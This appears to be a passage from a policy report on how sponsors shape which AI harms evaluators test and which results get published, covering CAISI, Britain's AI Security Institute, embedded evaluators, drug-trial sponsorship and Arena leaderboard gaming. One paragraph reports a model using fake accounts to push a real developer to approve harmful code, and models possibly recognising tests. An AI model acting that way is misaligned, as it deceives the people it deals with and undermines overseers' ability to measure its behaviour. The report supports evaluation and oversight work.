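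Reuel and colleagues looked at the social effects that these evaluators mostly leave out. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, and scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The scores were 0 for no mention of a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without a clear method and 3 for a detailed account.

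Developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. That comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because the researchers counted company reports whether or not they mentioned these subjects, but found third-party work by searching for evaluations of them, which was unlikely to pick up papers that ignored them. The trend in the companies' own reports is more informative. Their average score on environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, as most companies stopped reporting costs they had shown they could report.

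Other gaps come more from how people test for harms than from which harms they choose. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks used fixed tests for known problems only, while two were designed to discover entirely unforeseen ones. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists safety among several interacting agents as a remaining gap, even though nine of its 40 main benchmarks cover it, and warns that a risk can look well covered when the methods are narrow. These weaknesses affect many kinds of test, so a sponsor's choice of subject can't fully explain them.

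### Does the money explain the gaps?

Some of the gaps match what sponsors want. Companies dislike publishing embarrassing facts about their electricity use, and they now disclose little about it in their reports. The evaluators with the best access test for weapons and deception, the subjects that governments and the largest philanthropies prefer.

The companies, the British institute and the largest philanthropies all give bias low priority, but academic researchers have produced many tests for it. *Bench-2-CoP* counted more than 56,000 questions on discriminatory bias, against about 1,600 on hacking. The field still seems to lack bias testing by people with inside access who can report a problem before a model goes on sale. A sponsor that wanted to fill this gap would have to negotiate access with the companies, because writing more questions would not be enough.

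Even a close match does not prove that the sponsor caused the pattern. Companies, philanthropies and several governments all support hacking tests, so any one of them could withdraw without ending the work. Funders and researchers may also be responding to the same events. If a new model is much better at hacking than earlier ones, researchers will want to study it and sponsors will want to fund them, without either having to persuade the other.

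Reuel and colleagues attribute sparse reporting on privacy and on the working conditions of data workers partly to a lack of reliable methods for testing them. That doesn't explain the sparse reporting on environmental costs, which companies used to disclose. One company developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that firms kept quiet to avoid looking bad. This admission is stronger evidence than a pattern of reporting that fits companies' interests, because it gives a motive, though it comes from one anonymous person.

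The developer who blamed the political climate for the low priority given to bias spoke in September 2025, under President Trump. But the average bias score in companies' release reports fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.23 in the third quarter of that year, before Trump won the November election. By the third quarter of 2025 it had risen to 1.09. Different companies released models in each quarter, so the averages are noisy, but they don't suggest that federal policy started the decline.

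There is also no neutral answer to how many tests each harm deserves. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are among real users. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, a ratio of about two to one. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations. By this measure, users would get hateful answers about six times as often as harmful answers about self-harm:

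(0.049 × 0.0014) / (0.022 × 0.0005) ≈ 6

An answer about self-harm might still do far more damage, so a funder that cares most about frequency will choose different tests from one that cares most about severity, and both can have good reasons.

### Other ways to pay

AI companies and philanthropies now pay for most third-party assessments. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators who compete for the companies' business will end up approving whatever they see, as they say financial auditors did before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

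An industry levy would make every large AI company contribute to a common fund. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. No company could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. But if an industry body ran the fund, the companies could still influence its priorities together. They would also still control access to their models unless a law required them to grant it. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for many more audits, but that doesn't show the audits would be better.

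A regulator could run the pool instead and assign an evaluator to each company, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. It would also give the government more say over what evaluators test, a drawback if the concern is official influence. Changing the payer would not help much if the regulator could drop a subject for political reasons.

Insurers have reason to want accurate tests, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They would be most interested in harms that lead to claims, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a customer's records. They would have less reason to pay for tests of harms that victims can't prove in court, or of a disaster too large for any insurer to cover. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove their reason to test for those risks.

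Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with especially strict rules for health and defence. This would give military buyers more influence, but it could still improve safety if independent experts chose the methods and examined the whole company instead of only the features the buyer wanted.

Part of the case for multi-year public funding comes from Africa. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 African evaluation projects, all of which relied on temporary resources. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, had to combine computing credits and other support from five short-term sources. Projects like these can produce a good test but may not be able to repeat it when a company updates its model.

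The researchers judged how freely the African participants in each project could choose, run, publish and repeat their tests. Only two projects rated highly. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a Hewlett Foundation grant, and SAfriSenti in South Africa relied on university equipment, some rented computing and volunteers. Both controlled the design of their tests and the resources to run them. Teams that controlled only the design were rated partially independent at most.

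This link is partly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledge, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. None of the 12 projects had long-term funding, so the study can't show that such funding would have improved them. It does show that money isn't always the main obstacle. A study of AI in pregnancy care needed only one consumer graphics card and used scans from hospitals in five African countries, but Spanish researchers led it, and the paper credits its African co-authors only with collecting images.

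Government-run tests can have the same problem. In a joint exercise by several national AI institutes, Kenya designed tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes ran them and set the scoring rules. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. There is also no record of Canada, a rich country, running models in any of the three joint exercises, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues therefore want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the tests, and they also want steadier funding.

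Britain's AI Security Institute, with its own budget and staff, comes closer to what they want. Brundage and colleagues say it publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers. But a minister still removed bias from its remit. An evaluator that wants to keep testing a subject after its main sponsor loses interest probably needs several long-term funders, and access to models that doesn't depend on any of them.

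## Do sponsors influence which results are published?

A sponsor can pay for all the right tests and still mislead the public by publishing only some of the results. Selective publication is harder to spot than a gap in testing because outsiders rarely know which tests an agency has run.

### How results go missing

Defence and intelligence agencies can classify evaluation results. The test harness they asked for in March 2026 has to run on secret and top secret systems, so they will presumably classify many of its findings. They would often be right to do so, because a list of the situations in which a military planning system fails would help an enemy.

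Officials can also keep the rules private. The White House has declined to publish its voluntary framework for AI security, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Until it comes out, the public can't tell which tests the companies have agreed to, or whether anyone intends to publish the results.

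Private contracts restrict publication too. Brundage and colleagues write that AI companies usually share confidential information with outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Many evaluators have to show the company a draft. This lets the company correct mistakes and remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but it may also let it cut an embarrassing finding without readers knowing.

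Sometimes the evaluator agrees from the start that the results will stay private. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini using encryption that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The test was partly meant to show that the method worked, so confidentiality may have been a reasonable condition for Google's cooperation. Although the encryption solved the problem of access to the model, the public still could not see the results.

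Evaluators' fear of losing access to a company's next model is the hardest influence to document. If an evaluator never writes a harsh sentence because they want to stay on good terms with the company, there is no deleted text to find.

Finally, a sponsor chooses what to announce. GovConExec's *NIST Review* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Such announcements are more worrying when the details are never published, but CAISI also published its detailed comparison, so readers could check whether it supported him.

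### Whose models get a public report?

The table lists the main AI model evaluations that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had published by late 2026. It leaves out papers about testing methods and is probably incomplete.

| Evaluator | Models tested | Main subjects | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | five language models (May 2024) | chemistry and biology, hacking, agents, safeguards | no |
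| British institute and CAISI's predecessor | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) | biology, hacking, software development, safeguards | yes |
| British institute and CAISI's predecessor | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | biology, hacking, software development | yes |
| CAISI | three DeepSeek models (September 2025) | general ability, hijacking, jailbreaks, propaganda | yes |
| CAISI | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | general ability, propaganda | yes |
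| British institute | more than 30 leading models (December 2025) | trends in dangerous abilities and safeguards | mostly not |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | general ability, cost | yes |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (2026) | includes hijacking | yes |
| British institute | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and newer models (2026) | harmful behaviour by AI agents | yes |

All four reports that CAISI issued under that name are about Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. The centre does not appear to have published a full report on an American model since 2024, although it has agreements to test models from at least five American companies.

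CAISI's predecessor published unfavourable results about an American product. Its 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. So a voluntary agreement with a company doesn't have to prevent publication. The change came after the Trump administration renamed the centre and gave it a mandate that includes American "dominance" of standards, which makes a political explanation plausible.

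There are also innocent explanations. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release their models' weights, so anyone can download and test the models without permission. The leading American models are mostly closed, so CAISI needs a company's help to test one before release, and a company that expected a damaging report could refuse. Because nationality and openness are correlated in the table, it can't show which of them affects which results are published.

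One way to separate them would be to look at American open-weight models. CAISI used one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as a comparison in its DeepSeek evaluation, so it was clearly free to test the model and publish the scores. It could have written a full report on gpt-oss as easily as one on Kimi. But its instructions under President Trump's AI Action Plan were to study Chinese models, and staff in a small centre may simply have followed them.

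Another purpose of testing before release is to let the company fix faults before criminals find them. Companies later make some of these results public. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found security faults in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had then repaired. Such disclosures are useful to the public, but the company decides how to describe its own faults.

CAISI has released more about foreign models than American ones, but this doesn't show that it is hiding bad results. A government that wanted to advertise American AI would have good reason to publish flattering tests of American models, and CAISI has published few of those either.

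A fixed release date would make it easier to tell whether CAISI was withholding results. It could promise to publish a summary 90 days after a model goes on sale, whatever the result. Security researchers often give software makers about that long to fix a flaw before disclosing it. CAISI could leave out dangerous details and still give the overall finding, and a missing summary would be obvious. Companies might stop volunteering their models, so the promise would probably need legal backing.

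### Britain tests American models

Britain's institute has recently been more willing to criticise an American model by name. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the test. Because the disagreement is public, other researchers can try to settle it.

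However, the institute can publish only what it has been able to test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Later that month the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

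The dispute seems to have been short. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that by 12 October Britain's AI minister was saying the institute would keep its access before release. But a government had delayed a foreign evaluator's work just by asking companies to hold back their models, without interfering with a draft or classifying anything. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced AI.

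In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the renamed CAISI, the US government's own AI testing body, to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has shown that this changed or blocked a result, but it does bring people with a political interest in the results closer to the people who decide what to publish.

### Companies and their evaluators

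Several American states have passed or proposed laws on independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies currently control the terms of outside evaluation, whether they pay the evaluator or only invite it. They cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators can learn about a model and given them very little time. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the subject, but the reports they cite come from several other groups.

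In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later. The companies were planning to "embed" evaluators, giving them roughly the access of an employee. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish.

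The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another. A third person told Reuters that the secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing used to train a model is commercially sensitive, but it also helps evaluators estimate how capable the next model will be.

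Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new evaluators must submit their reports for its review and approval until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

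Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A right to approve a report gives a company much more control than a right to remove trade secrets from it. The approval right also applies to new evaluators, who have the least reputation to protect them in a dispute. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its partnership with the consulting firm, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

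Anthropic later published better terms for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR researchers now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, though the company can still require some redactions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto publication and can remove information only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR can tell the public about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

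METR has published criticism under arrangements of this kind. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

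The August report also shows how a company can give a misleading impression without hiding a test or saying anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. According to the public version, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. That is less than two, but most readers of the public version would probably have imagined a lower figure. They learned about the difference because an outsider had read both versions and could write about them.

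An evaluator may be free to state its conclusions but not to publish all the evidence for them. For an earlier report on four companies, METR let each company approve which of its confidential evidence could appear, but gave none of them editorial control. Readers could trust that the conclusions were METR's own, but had to rely on its judgement for some of the evidence.

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed minimum conditions for independent work. Dave and colleagues summarise them as covering access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators with a conflict of interest should step aside. These conditions deal with pressure on the evaluator's judgement, but an impartial evaluator could meet all of them and still have a contract that blocks publication of the report. In September 2026 a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey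 Hinton set out further conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

A good contract would therefore give the evaluator the final decision on publication. The company could have a few weeks to point out errors and could remove only the kinds of information listed in advance. METR's terms come close to this, but they depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and a company that dislikes such terms can look for a more obliging evaluator. That will be harder in Illinois, which will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

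Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. The plan would protect trade secrets well, but the public would have to trust the oversight body. If politicians controlled that body, the government could influence what is published instead of the company.

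### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship than AI does. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared drug or medical device studies according to who paid for them.

The main measure was a risk ratio:

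risk ratio = share of industry-sponsored studies with a favourable outcome / share of other studies with a favourable outcome

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that a treatment worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured the treatment, for example, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Only four papers compared results on harm, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

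Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. This is evidence against sloppy research as the cause of the bias, which may instead come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also be good at picking drugs that work. The review can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random.

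An AI company that tests its own model is in much the same position as a drug company that tests its own drug. A defence agency that tests a model before buying it is more like a hospital. It will suffer if the test makes the model look better than it is, so there is little reason to expect a similar bias. However, agencies also judge their own programmes, and a manager who needs next year's budget has a reason to want favourable results. So does a government that promotes its national AI industry. Such pressure doesn't always keep failures from being published. In TrojAI's final report, the manager and the funded teams described many of their own.

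Medicine's main remedy is to register trials in advance. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record the question, the version of the system and the methods, and would have to explain any later changes. The published report would separate planned tests from anything the evaluator tried afterwards. CAISI did part of this when it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results.

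Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, but it lets the public know how many results to expect. If an agency registers 12 tests and publishes 8, people can ask about the other four. Publishing the plan for a safety test, however, could help a developer prepare for it. To avoid this, the evaluator could first publish only a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the plan says. Once the evaluator released the plan, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text hadn't changed. For classified tests, an agency could at least publish the number it ran.

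### The best of 27 attempts

Companies can also be selective about which results they reveal on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers to the same question. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many private versions of a model and reveal only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

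Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would have been too high. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of the 27 would score about 20 points above its true level on average, while a company that entered only one version would gain nothing on average. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against the other model, a small advantage that can matter where many models have similar scores. When Singh and her colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

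They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models had together received 30%. A company can use this data to train its models to please Arena's voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and said the policy was fair because any company could submit more models. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for models that the public couldn't use. They have a point, since trying several versions and releasing the best is normal product development, and new votes after release should gradually reduce the effect of luck on a score. But a company with the staff to build 27 versions gets more chances at a lucky score than one that can build only two. The operators agreed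 to change how they selected models to show users. They had already tightened their rules in April 2025, after Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

Defence leaderboards are open to the same problem if vendors can practise in private. TrojAI reduced this risk by posting a score after each attempt and checking promising detectors on models that nobody had practised on. The Pentagon's planned test harness could also reduce it by recording every version a vendor submits, including any it withdraws. Buyers would then know whether a score of 90 came from the first attempt or the twenty-seventh, even if the results were never published.
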